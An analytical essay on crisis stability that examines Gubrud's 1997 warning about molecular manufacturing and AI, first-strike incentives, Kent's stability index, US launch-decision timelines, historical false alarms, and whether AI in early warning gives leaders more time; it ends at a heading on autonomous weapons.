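# Shrinking warning time, secret arsenals and covert sabotage: how crisis stability can fail

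## Crisis stability and the fear of being struck first

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis expects to do better by attacking first than by waiting. The idea grew out of the nuclear confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither government wanted a nuclear war, but each had to consider that the other might decide war was unavoidable and strike first to limit the damage it would suffer. Weapons that can survive an attack reduce this danger because they leave little to gain from striking first. Without them, a crisis can turn into a war that both governments were trying to avoid.

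In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud warned that technology expected at the time would undo this condition. Gubrud, who worked in the University of Maryland's physics department, wrote the paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. He assumed two inventions that did not exist: molecular manufacturing, in which "assemblers" build products molecule by molecule and also copy themselves, and artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can replace a human brain in any phase of industry or war.

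His abstract summarizes the chain of events. Older weapons, including nuclear ones, become vulnerable to new kinds of attack, and warning and decision times shrink. Arsenals change so quickly and secretly that governments lose confidence in their ability to retaliate. Hidden devices for spying and sabotage make it hard to distinguish confrontation from war. States that lag behind become afraid, the balance of power shifts abruptly, and the crisis ends in rearmament and large-scale war before the technology stabilizes.

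Gubrud thought AI could do this without assemblers: "Information technology alone may lead to essentially the same dilemmas." He argued that people limit the pace of military production and operations because they tire, go home and sometimes refuse. A military that runs without them would not have these limits. Nobody has built an assembler since, so the paper's relevance today depends mostly on this short passage near its end.

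As a precedent, he pointed to the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He read that crisis as the peak of a longer one, brought on by the arrival of missiles that cut tactical warning to minutes. The precedent is fair, but it also counts against his forecast, because that transition, though very dangerous, ended without a war, in what he himself called a stalemate. He therefore had to explain why the next transition should go worse, and his explanation was the incentives to move first.

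### What the terms mean

Gubrud took his two main concepts from Cold War strategy. He called a crisis unstable if moving first would give a significant advantage in the fighting that follows. Moving first could mean an all-out attack, mobilisation, forward deployment or the seizure of particular objectives. An arms race is unstable if a side can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead in numbers or new technology. When a rival can match every increase and a small lead changes little, neither side has much reason to rush.

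The two properties interact, and analysts have long studied them together. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, covers both in one chapter. For example, a missile defence too thin to stop a full first strike may still stop the weakened retaliation of a country whose forces have just been hit. Building such a defence can therefore set off an arms race, and having it can make a first strike look less suicidal.

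Gubrud's assemblers are an extreme case of arms-race instability. He supposed that a self-copying factory might double about every fifteen minutes, so a rival that started an hour earlier would be four doublings ahead and sixteen times as strong. Starting to build therefore becomes a kind of first move, and building alone can start a crisis before any force has left its base.

Early attacks also differ in motive. A state pre-empts when it believes the other side is about to attack. It wages preventive war against a more distant threat, such as a rival that will be stronger in five years. *The Advantage of Moving First Versus a First-Mover Advantage* makes the same distinction and notes that governments sometimes present both as self-defence. Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption; its bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive.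 Gubrud did not always distinguish the two. He described a superpower that sees a competitor catching up quickly and feels compelled to launch a "preemptive" attack, but attacking to stop a rival from overtaking is preventive war. The distinction matters for his argument because shorter warning encourages pre-emption and abrupt shifts in power encourage preventive war, so a remedy for one may not address the other.

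A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive an attack, and strategists call it assured when both sides believe it would come. A counterforce attack targets the forces needed for retaliation and the system that commands them, not cities. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a lecture handout, defines D1 as the damage the United States could inflict on the Soviet Union by striking first, and D2 as the damage it could inflict after absorbing a Soviet counterforce strike. D2 is presumably always smaller than D1, and the difference is the damage the Soviet Union would avoid by striking first.

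A nuclear force depends on its command system, the sensors, links, people and procedures through which it receives warnings and orders. If that system fails, the force may be useless even if its missiles survive an attack. An enemy may also find the command system easier to attack than the weapons. By the mid-1980s, specialists generally accepted that both superpowers would be safer if each were confident that its command system could survive an attack.

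### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its classic form in a 1958 paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), titled "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". He began with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and may shoot first for that reason. The householder can see this, and the burglar can see that he sees it, so fear alone can give each man a reason to fire.

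Governments were working on the same problem. *Stability*, a classified US paper from October 1958, built a mathematical model of surprise attack and retaliation between missile forces to judge inspection proposals. Two years later, in passages of *On Thermonuclear War* reproduced by the Hudson Institute, the strategist Herman Kahn wrote that striking first will be an advantage in most postures short of automatic mutual annihilation. He added that the easiest way to put an unintended strain on an enemy is to have a force that looks "trigger-happy".

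Glenn Kent's memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008) quotes Schelling as saying that a country may be safer if its enemy's forces cannot be destroyed in a first strike. Such an enemy has less reason to fear an attack and therefore less reason to launch one. On this view, a country can make itself less safe by becoming too good at destroying its rival's weapons.

A few lines of algebra bring out the logic. Suppose that a government which strikes first expects to lose L1, because some retaliation will get through. If the other side strikes first, the government loses L2, which is larger. If nobody strikes, it loses nothing. Let p be the probability that the other side will attack. Waiting then costs p × L2 on average, and striking first costs L1. Striking first is the cheaper choice when

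p × L2 > L1, that is, when p > L1/L2.

The ratio L1/L2 is the probability of enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. For a country that would lose 80 units by going first and 100 by going second, this threshold is 80 percent. If a new counterforce weapon let the country destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, so that it would lose only 30 units by going first, the threshold would fall to 30 percent. Striking first could then minimize the country's expected losses even if its leaders thought the enemy would probably not attack.

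Ordinary deterrence still holds in the second case, because a loss of 30 is a catastrophe compared with peace. Kent, a US Air Force general who later worked at RAND, a research corporation that began by working for the Air Force, said he had long been uneasy about this comparison. Cold War planners compared the losses from starting a war with those of the status quo, which are zero, and were reassured to find that war was always worse. Kent argued that leaders in a crisis would instead compare striking first with the chance of being struck first.

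So far p has been a fixed number, but the other government is making the same calculation. If country A's threshold drops to 0.3, country B has more reason to expect an attack and is more tempted to strike first. Knowing this, A raises its own estimate of p. Suppose, for illustration, that each side starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the other will attack for reasons unconnected with fear, and adds to it some fraction b of the probability that it thinks the other side assigns to an attack. The estimates settle at 0.1/(1 − b). If b is 0.5, they settle at 0.2, and two countries with thresholds of 0.3 both wait. If b is 0.8, they rise from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.244, 0.295 and 0.336, and eventually approach 0.5. The fourth revision crosses the threshold of 0.3, although nothing has changed except the two governments' estimates. Countries with thresholds of 0.8 would go through the same revisions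 and still wait. The formula has the same form as the multiplier in Keynesian economics, and Schelling had trained as a Keynesian modeller.

The spiral is not inevitable even in theory. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a bargaining game in which two sides choose how aggressively to behave. Aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other only if conflict would do little harm and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise the game works like Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each has reason to swerve if the other seems resolute. Nuclear war would do great harm, so most nuclear crises would seem to belong to this safer class. But an effective disarming strike would reduce the harm to the attacker and increase the advantage of moving first. A technology that made such a strike look feasible would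 therefore make a crisis less like Chicken and more like Schelling's staircase.

Leaders may also not reason this way at all. Glasser, in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, cautioned that "incentives to strike first" covers more than one type of incentive. Another RAND analyst, Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, thought that leaders in a nuclear crisis may feel more compelled than tempted to strike, and he tried to identify the dangerous ideas that could lead them to do so. This is a reason to read the threshold as a description of pressure, not as a prediction that a cabinet will calculate it and act on the result.

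### Putting a number on it

Kent wanted a measure that covered both sides at once. He distinguished crisis instability, which can come from stress, bad information or a misreading of the enemy, from first-strike instability, which comes from the structure and posture of the nuclear forces alone. He did not believe that anyone could quantify the wider problem of crisis instability, so he set out to quantify first-strike instability. His index appeared in *First-Strike Stability*, the 1989 RAND report he wrote with David Thaler. The report defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first.

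The calculation begins with a simulated first strike. The attacker hits the most rewarding targets first, starting with missile submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos, and last, if at all, the areas where submarines are patrolling or bombers are already in the air. The result is the number of weapons each side has left to use against what the other values, which for Kent meant population, war industry, military forces and leadership. A curve then converts those weapons into damage. It flattens as the best targets run out and differs between countries. In Kent's figures, 2,000 weapons could damage 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American assets were more concentrated.

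Each side's cost is the damage it suffers plus a smaller term for the damage that it fails to inflict:

C = D(own) + λ × (1 − D(enemy)).

Kent set λ at 0.3, on the assumption that governments care more about protecting themselves than about hurting the enemy. If both sides lose 70 per cent of what they value, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. With C1 as the cost of going first and C2 as the cost of going second, the index is

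(C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union).

It runs from 0, where at least one side could strike without loss to itself, to 1, where neither side gains by striking first.

Each factor is also the simpler model's threshold, with a fuller account of cost replacing L1 and L2. The index is therefore the product of the two sides' thresholds, and it falls when either side becomes easier to tempt into striking first.

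In a hypothetical example, the country struck first loses 80 per cent of what it values. If its forces are well protected, it can destroy 75 per cent of what the attacker values in return. If they are exposed, it can destroy only 30 per cent. The table shows how much a country loses if it strikes first and if it strikes second.

| Whose forces are well protected | Country A | Country B | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
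| Both | 0.81 / 0.875 | 0.81 / 0.875 | 0.86 |
| Only A's | 0.36 / 0.875 | 0.81 / 1.01 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.36 / 1.01 | 0.36 / 1.01 | 0.13 |

The middle row supports Schelling's odd conclusion. Country A has excellent forces and an exposed enemy, and the index is less than half of what it would be if the enemy's forces were safe too. A's threshold has fallen to 0.41 because striking first now spares it so much damage. B's has also fallen, from 0.93 to 0.80, although B can barely protect itself by striking. Most of the fall in B's threshold comes from the λ term, because B loses the means to hurt A if it waits. With λ at zero, B's threshold would be 0.94. How dangerous an exposed country is to its neighbours therefore depends partly on how much it values revenge, which can't be determined by counting missiles.

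The index can give the same value for different crises. A product of 0.33 can mean that one country is strongly tempted to strike first and the other is nearly indifferent, or that both have thresholds of about 0.57. Kent used the index to compare one set of forces with another and did not claim that it measured the absolute level of stability in any given case.

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, an earlier version of the analysis, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability in the superpower forces of the time. They also found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could even reduce it, because the types of weapon and the way they were based mattered more than the totals. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) extended the method to missile defence and concluded that both superpowers could build enough to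 stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without harming stability. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level.

This framework shows where each of Gubrud's three mechanisms would act. Secret and untested arsenals make the costs harder to estimate, since a government that does not know what the other side has built cannot know how much a first strike would save or how much it would lose by waiting. Shorter warning time mainly affects p, because a government with less time to check is more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack. Hidden sabotage devices can affect both p and the costs. Their discovery may look like the start of an attack, and if they could disable a retaliatory force, they also raise the cost of waiting. The index covers only the costs, so much of what Gubrud feared belongs to the part of crisis stability that Kent thought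 nobody could measure.

### How often does it happen?

History supports this theory much less than one would expect. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen" (*International Security*, 1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 in a standard data set. He found only three in which the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack in 1967. Even in these cases, he found other motives as well. His explanation was largely political. The state that fires first looks like the aggressor and may lose the sympathy of allies and of its own public, so leaders often accept the military disadvantage of waiting.

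Counts that combine pre-emptive and preventive wars are far higher than counts of pre-emptive wars alone, at roughly a fifth to a third of major interstate wars since Napoleon. But the higher figure does not support the theory of reciprocal fear of surprise attack, which is about pre-emption. Most wars in which the attacker strikes early seem to begin because of what it expects to happen in some years' time.

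The bargaining theory of war gives a reason to expect Reiter's result. War is costly to both sides, so there is normally a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that an advantage from striking first leads directly to war only when it is large enough to eliminate that range. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1, war would cost each of them 0.1, and striking first improves a country's expected share by f. The range of settlements that both prefer to striking first is then 0.2 − 2f wide. It narrows from 0.2 with no first-strike advantage to 0.1 when f is 0.05, and it disappears once f passes 0.1. Few real first-strike advantages are that large relative to the costs of war, and the costs of nuclear war are enormous.

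In the same example, a first-strike advantage too small to cause a pre-emptive war still halves the room for agreement, and some other miscalculation may then turn a dispute violent. Such a war would not be included in Reiter's count, because a historian would code it as a war about territory even though the first-strike advantage had contributed to it.

More importantly, a rare event can still account for most of the risk. Three wars in 67 is about 4 per cent, but one of the three was the First World War, which killed some nine million soldiers. The disproportion is greater with nuclear weapons. If the yearly chance of a pre-emptive nuclear war were one in a thousand, and such a war would kill a hundred million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. But we could not distinguish a chance of one in a thousand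 from zero using a record of 67 wars, almost all of them between states without nuclear weapons.

The record also contains no war that began when leaders had only minutes to decide. Gubrud's defenders can rightly say that he was describing conditions Reiter's leaders never faced, but that leaves his forecast with hardly any historical evidence in its favour. The superpowers did face such conditions from about 1960, and they went through several severe crises without either one pre-empting. The political restraint that Reiter described may explain this. Both governments may also have seen the danger and spent heavily on forces that could survive an attack, in which case the theory helped to prevent the outcome it predicted.

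Reiter's evidence does not support Gubrud's claim that a runaway crisis of this kind "would likely erupt" into large-scale war. Leaders have been much more willing to wait than the reciprocal fear of surprise attack would suggest, and a technology that makes striking first somewhat more attractive probably would not change that by itself. Still, in a rare and severe crisis, new technology could lower the threshold for striking and raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other is about to strike. The outcome could be bad enough to justify concern even at a low probability.

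How far any technology does this depends a good deal on how governments use it. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020), Christopher Chyba, a physicist and arms-control scholar at Princeton, proposed sorting technologies by how fast they are advancing and spreading, what they mean for deterrence and defence, and whether they bear directly on leaders' decisions in a crisis. Deployment and doctrine can then make a technology's effect worse or milder. The RAND calculations support this for older hardware, since how missiles were based did more for stability than how many there were. One of Chyba's examples was persistent monitoring from overhead. A government that can watch its rival's missile bases around the clock may be able to see that no attack is coming, and so keep its estimate of p low in a crisis. But if the same pictures went to a force whose doctrine is to destroy mobile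 launchers before they can fire, the rival would have a reason to launch early.

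## How much time an alarm leaves, and what it is used for

Warning time is the interval between detecting an attack and its arrival. Decision time is what remains for judgment after subtracting the minutes needed to assess the alarm, brief the leader and carry out an order. Gubrud expected both to shrink, but they can change separately. Faster assessment lengthens decision time, and a slow conference call shortens it, even when warning time stays the same.

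### The thirty-minute budget

Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer and persistent critic of the American alert posture, reconstructed the US procedure minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). A satellite detects the heat of a Russian rocket about one minute after launch. By minute 4, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, they notify the president, and whichever advisers can be reached join by telephone or video over the next five minutes. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president in the tenth minute.

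Ground radars pick up the Russian missiles between minutes 10 and 15. The president has until about minute 17 to decide. The Pentagon then checks his identity and transmits the order by minute 20. Crews authenticate it and unlock their missiles by minute 22, and the silo missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

The president therefore has about seven minutes out of thirty, and he spends some of them waiting for radar confirmation. If it comes at minute 15, he has two minutes left.

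Other estimates range from two or three minutes at best, in Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, to the ten at most that Blair gave The Japan Times (2017). They differ because they allow different amounts of time for assessment and leave different margins at the end. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gives 18 to 28 minutes, but this covers the whole command process as well as the decision.

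The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Blair says that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real events. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016) opens with a remark by Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, that the system is "not designed to debate the decision".

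### Submarines and gliders

Blair's figures can be applied to other attacks. Ten minutes pass before the president has heard the briefing, and another ten between his decision and the last silo missile's launch. If an attacking missile flies for F minutes, he has at most F − 20 minutes to decide in time for the silo missiles to escape. If he only has to get an order out before Washington is hit, for submarines to carry out later, he has F − 13 minutes, because transmission takes three.

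| Attack | Flight time, minutes | Time to decide if silo missiles must escape | Time to decide if only the order must get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, ordinary path | 30 | 10 | 17 |
| Intercontinental missile, flattened path | 21 | 1 | 8 |
| Submarine missile from 2,800 km | 15 | none | 2 |
| Submarine missile from close range, flattened path | 10 or less | none | none |
| Hypersonic glider over 7,500 km | 25 to 30 | 5 to 10 | 12 to 17 |

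Wright and Fetter (2026) calculated the intercontinental flight times in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* for a missile fired at Washington from Vypolzovo, the nearest Russian missile field. A flattened, or "depressed", path shortens the flight by nine minutes but reduces the payload by a fifth. The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the 15-minute figure is a manufacturer's claim for a proposed non-nuclear submarine missile, reported in the Lexington Institute's *Non-Nuclear Missile Answers New Targeting Needs*.

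Of the three kinds of weapon, the submarine missile shortens the available time most. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, found that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles flown on depressed trajectories could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away in roughly the time that bombers need to escape. Attacking hardened targets such as silos would have required a manoeuvring warhead, so the danger was mainly to bombers and to the people who give the orders. A submarine missile could kill the president at minute 10, leaving his successor trying to find out what had happened while missiles aimed at the silos were still twenty minutes away.

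A hypersonic glide weapon rides a rocket to high altitude and then glides through the upper atmosphere, where it can steer. Air resistance slows the glider down, while ballistic warheads are already very fast. Wright and Fetter calculate that a glider starting its glide at 6.5 kilometres per second would need more than 20 minutes to cover 6,000 kilometres. With the launch added, the journey takes about as long as an ordinary ballistic missile's, although commentators often say that these weapons cut warning time.

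The glider's main advantage is that it flies low. A ground radar can detect an object 50 kilometres up from only about 800 kilometres away, a distance a glider covers in three or four minutes. Satellites would still detect the rocket at launch, but radar confirmation would come about six minutes after the president's last chance to order the silo missiles launched. Russia has deployed few such gliders, and a large attack would still consist mostly of ballistic missiles that radars detect in time. But in a small glider attack on the command system, a government would have to decide whether to launch with evidence from only one kind of sensor.

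More exotic attacks would leave even less time. A weapon placed in orbit disguised as a satellite could come down in as little as 90 seconds, according to Wright and Fetter, and five warheads might be enough to hit the main command posts around Washington and Omaha. They think an adversary would try this only if it already believed nuclear war was likely. Blair thinks stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight, leaving no warning.

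On flight time alone, what Gubrud forecast had largely happened before he wrote. Half-hour missile flights between continents date from the end of the 1950s, and submarines that could cut the time to a few minutes followed soon afterwards. Because submarines had already left governments no usable time, new weapons cannot shorten it much further, but they can remove the checks that governments have relied on when they did have time.

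### Launch on warning

The deadline at minute 17 exists because of launch on warning, the option of firing missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how the United States acquired this option. Radars built in the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, and satellites deployed in the early 1970s gave more. Blair recalled practising the procedure a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974. By the end of the 1970s, the American war plan included a version of launch on warning.

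Officials disagreed about launch on warning from the beginning. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told a general that the United States would never do it, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to have enough left after an attack. Harold Brown, who held the same post under President Carter, thought the option made an attack on American silos "relatively risky and unattractive". In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued for cancelling the option. He wrote that warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would strike silos the Soviet Union had already emptied.

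Launch on warning can discourage a first strike, because a rival gains less by attacking if it suspects that the silos will be empty when its warheads arrive. But it also allows a false alarm to start a war. A directive from President Reagan tried to keep the deterrent effect while limiting that risk. The United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but it would leave Soviet planners uncertain about whether it would launch before their warheads arrived.

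The United States still keeps the option of launching its silo missiles on warning. Wright and Fetter explain that under current doctrine the president can use it only if both satellites and radars detect the attack. This requirement for two systems that work on different physical principles is called "dual phenomenology". Russia seems to have a similar option, though Soviet and Russian doctrine is poorly documented. Soviet planners at first expected to ride out an attack because their warning systems were too weak for anything else. Blair argued that launch on warning later became central to their posture, and remarks by President Putin in October 2018 support this view.

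China appears to be moving in this direction. In December 2025 the Pentagon judged that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an early-warning counterstrike, which it likened to launch on warning (quoted in California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*). Erickson (2025), a specialist on the Chinese military, lists the main evidence: China has satellites that detect a launch within 90 seconds, a command centre that receives the alert in three to four minutes, and more than 100 silos loaded with missiles. In December 2024 it also fired several missiles in quick succession, which this posture requires it to be able to do.

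These are American intelligence judgments, and we cannot infer from the capability what orders Chinese commanders have. Korda (2026) reviewed the document for the Federation of American Scientists in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* and treated it as a useful indicator of the Pentagon's assessments. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and launch on warning would be compatible with that promise if the warning were true.

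### Three false alarms

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning computers. Missile crews received a preliminary alert, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. Meanwhile, duty officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none had detected a missile. The usual accounts say the check took about six minutes, so it ended before the point in Blair's timeline at which a president would be briefed.

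On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported one American missile and then four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the system, which had only recently entered service. Ground radars could not yet confirm or refute the report, because missiles from America would take perhaps 15 minutes to rise above their horizon. Petrov later said he was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

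The third case came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway on a path like that of an American submarine-launched missile. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, reportedly for the first time in an alert, and officers tracked the rocket until they could tell it was heading away from Russia. According to the most often repeated account, this took about eight minutes, though some specialists doubt that the alert was as serious as it was later made out to be.

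In 1979, the people checking the alarm bypassed the faulty computers and consulted the sensors directly. In 1995, the officers had to track the rocket for some minutes before its path showed whether it was a threat, and more computing power could not have replaced that wait. Petrov's case is less reassuring. He had to report before any radar evidence could exist, so he relied on his own judgment of what an American attack would look like, and another officer might have judged differently.

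### What a second check is worth

Suppose the probability of an attack on a tense night is 1 in 1,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of nights without one. Over 100,000 such nights, there are attacks on 100, and the sensor detects 99 of them. On the other 99,900 nights it gives 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so the probability that an alarm is real is about 9 per cent, even though the sensor is right 99 per cent of the time.

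A second sensor that is equally good and fails independently would confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks and only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. If both sensors give the alarm, the probability of attack rises to about 91 per cent. If the second gives no alarm, the probability falls back to 0.1 per cent, its level before the first alarm.

A government that has no time to consult the other sensor must either act on a 9 per cent chance that the attack is real or do nothing. If it always launched on one alarm, it would launch by mistake on 999 of the 100,000 nights. With a few minutes to wait for both sensors to agree, it would launch by mistake on about 10, but it would fail to launch in time against one more attack in every hundred.

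The value of a second sensor depends heavily on whether its false alarms are independent of the first's. Suppose that a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, such as bad data in a computer that serves both. The probability of attack after two alarms is then about 47 per cent instead of 91 per cent. If half the false alarms have a shared cause, it is only 16 per cent. In 1979 the fault lay in the computers that displayed the warning, so more sensors connected to the same screens would have made no difference.

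The probability leaders assign to an attack before an alarm matters as much as the sensors. If they think the chance is 1 in 100, one alarm raises it to 50 per cent. If they start at 1 in 10, one alarm raises it to 92 per cent, a higher figure than two alarms give on a calmer night. The mutual fear described earlier therefore makes each alarm more convincing without making the sensor more accurate. Nobody knows the right starting probability, because no large nuclear attack has ever taken place.

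Petrov's reasoning can be included in the same calculation. If only one real attack in twenty would open with as few as five missiles, while false alarms are usually small, the 9 per cent chance that his alarm was real falls to about 0.5 per cent. But an attack meant to kill the enemy's leaders might well be small, so the reasoning that worked in 1983 would be weaker against some of the weapons described above.

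### Leaders in a hurry

The best-known historical evidence on how leaders behave under time pressure comes from the political scientist Ole Holsti's *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), which compares the July 1914 crisis with the Cuban crisis of 1962. Holsti and his colleagues had coded the messages that European leaders wrote in 1914. As the crisis deepened, those leaders wrote more about time pressure. They came to believe their own side had few options left while their opponents still had many, which made it natural to expect the other side to give way.

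President Kennedy and his advisers had almost a week in October 1962 between seeing the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a response. Many of them favoured an air strike at first, but the group moved towards a blockade as they argued. Kennedy said afterwards that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours.

Holsti's comparison of 1914 and 1962 makes it plausible that haste narrows the options leaders consider. But it covers only two cases, and time was far from the only difference between them. The leaders of 1962 knew about 1914 and feared nuclear weapons. Both groups also had days to decide, so we can't infer from the comparison what a president would do with seven minutes.

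Evidence from the nuclear command system is thin and mostly anecdotal, but it supports the same conclusion. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. An internal critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but argued that policy should not require it. Petrov was a specialist who knew the weaknesses of his equipment, an advantage that a president would lack.

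### Whether AI gives time back

Many specialists expect AI to ease this problem. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The experts often mentioned better warning as a benefit. More sensors, and software that combines their data, could reduce false alarms and leave more opportunity to calm a crisis. US Strategic Command has presented AI as a way to speed up analysis while people still make the decisions. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that surveillance from space can give leaders extra time to follow a crisis as it develops.

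Software could shorten only part of Blair's timeline. It might cut the first assessment from four minutes to two, but it could not make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, and the five minutes spent getting advisers on the line depend on people. Saving two minutes would help when the president has only seven, but an attacker that switches to a depressed trajectory takes away nine.

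AI could do more for accuracy. If it cut the false-alarm rate of the sensor in the earlier example from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the probability that a single alarm meant an attack would rise from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent. Even without that improvement, confirmation by a second, independent sensor of the ordinary kind would raise the probability to 91 per cent. A government that skipped this check because it had better software would therefore be worse off.

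Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could combine infrared and radar data with records of past launches. He thought the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated system. He may be right, but nobody can measure that risk properly, because there are no recordings of a real attack for a model to learn from. Shaw and colleagues conclude that developers would need synthetic data, and they suggest that several distinct models vote on each alarm. Voting helps only to the extent that the models fail independently, and models trained on the same synthetic attacks could easily share a fault. An enemy that knew how the data had been made might find a way to exploit that fault.

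The opposing argument is that adversaries will respond by speeding up. The historical evidence that they would shorten missile flight times is weak. American planners worried for years that Soviet submarines would fire missiles on depressed trajectories, which shorten flight time, but the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged this unlikely. Changes in alert posture are a more serious concern. Trinkunas and Lin warn that states whose forces become easier to find and destroy may adopt launch on warning. China's recent preparations for launch on warning fit this pattern, but AI is not the only possible cause, since accurate American missiles and missile defences would give Beijing reason enough.

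A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because slow diplomatic channels give both sides time for restraint. If software finishes an assessment two minutes early, a government can give the president those minutes to decide or demand an answer two minutes sooner. It would be tempted to demand the earlier answer if it feared a quick attack on its command posts. AI therefore seems more likely to improve the quality of a warning than to give leaders more time to act on it, and even that improvement depends on keeping the separate check.

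### Riding out the attack

A state that is sure it can retaliate after an attack does not have to decide within minutes. It can absorb the attack, find out who launched it and respond hours or days later. A false alarm then does little harm, because the state waits and no warheads arrive.

This objection is strong for the United States. Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroys a large part of the American force, which has submarines at sea, bombers that can disperse and hundreds of hardened silos. Simulations by MIT researchers, described in an article in War on the Rocks, suggest that hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. Even in Blair's timeline of a prompt response, American submarines, the most survivable part of the force, do not begin to fire until minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded.

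Defenders of prompt launch can reply that it was meant to do more than save the missiles. American planners also wanted to hit "time urgent" targets, such as enemy missile bases and command centres, before the enemy could use them again. Odom's point about empty silos answers part of this argument well, but it is weaker if the enemy has held many missiles back. Submarines can also attack some of those targets.

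The objection is weaker when applied to the command system, because there are far fewer command posts than silos and a small attack might kill everyone with authority to order a launch. A government can prepare for this by moving a successor to a safe place in a crisis or by giving commanders authority to retaliate if the leadership dies. The Soviet Union did not trust its succession or its generals enough to rely on either, so it built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, Perimetr could enable a launch without further action by the leaders. Such arrangements can remove the need to decide in minutes, though each creates some risk of a launch that the leadership did not order.

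The objection is also less convincing for countries with smaller or more exposed forces. Missiles between India and Pakistan would fly for only a few minutes, leaving almost no time for launch on warning, and neither country has enough submarines to wait as the United States can. Russia has a large arsenal but keeps relatively few missile submarines at sea. Even in the United States, to ride out an attack, a president who had just heard that hundreds of warheads were on their way would have to believe that enough weapons, and enough of the command system, would survive.

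## Autonomous weapons facing each other at machine speed

A president who receives a missile alarm has minutes to decide, but armed drones that meet at sea or in the air may react to each other within seconds, too fast for the people who sent them to take part in the decision. Fighting could then begin without anyone deciding to start it, long before either government considered using nuclear weapons.

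### Automatic and autonomous weapons

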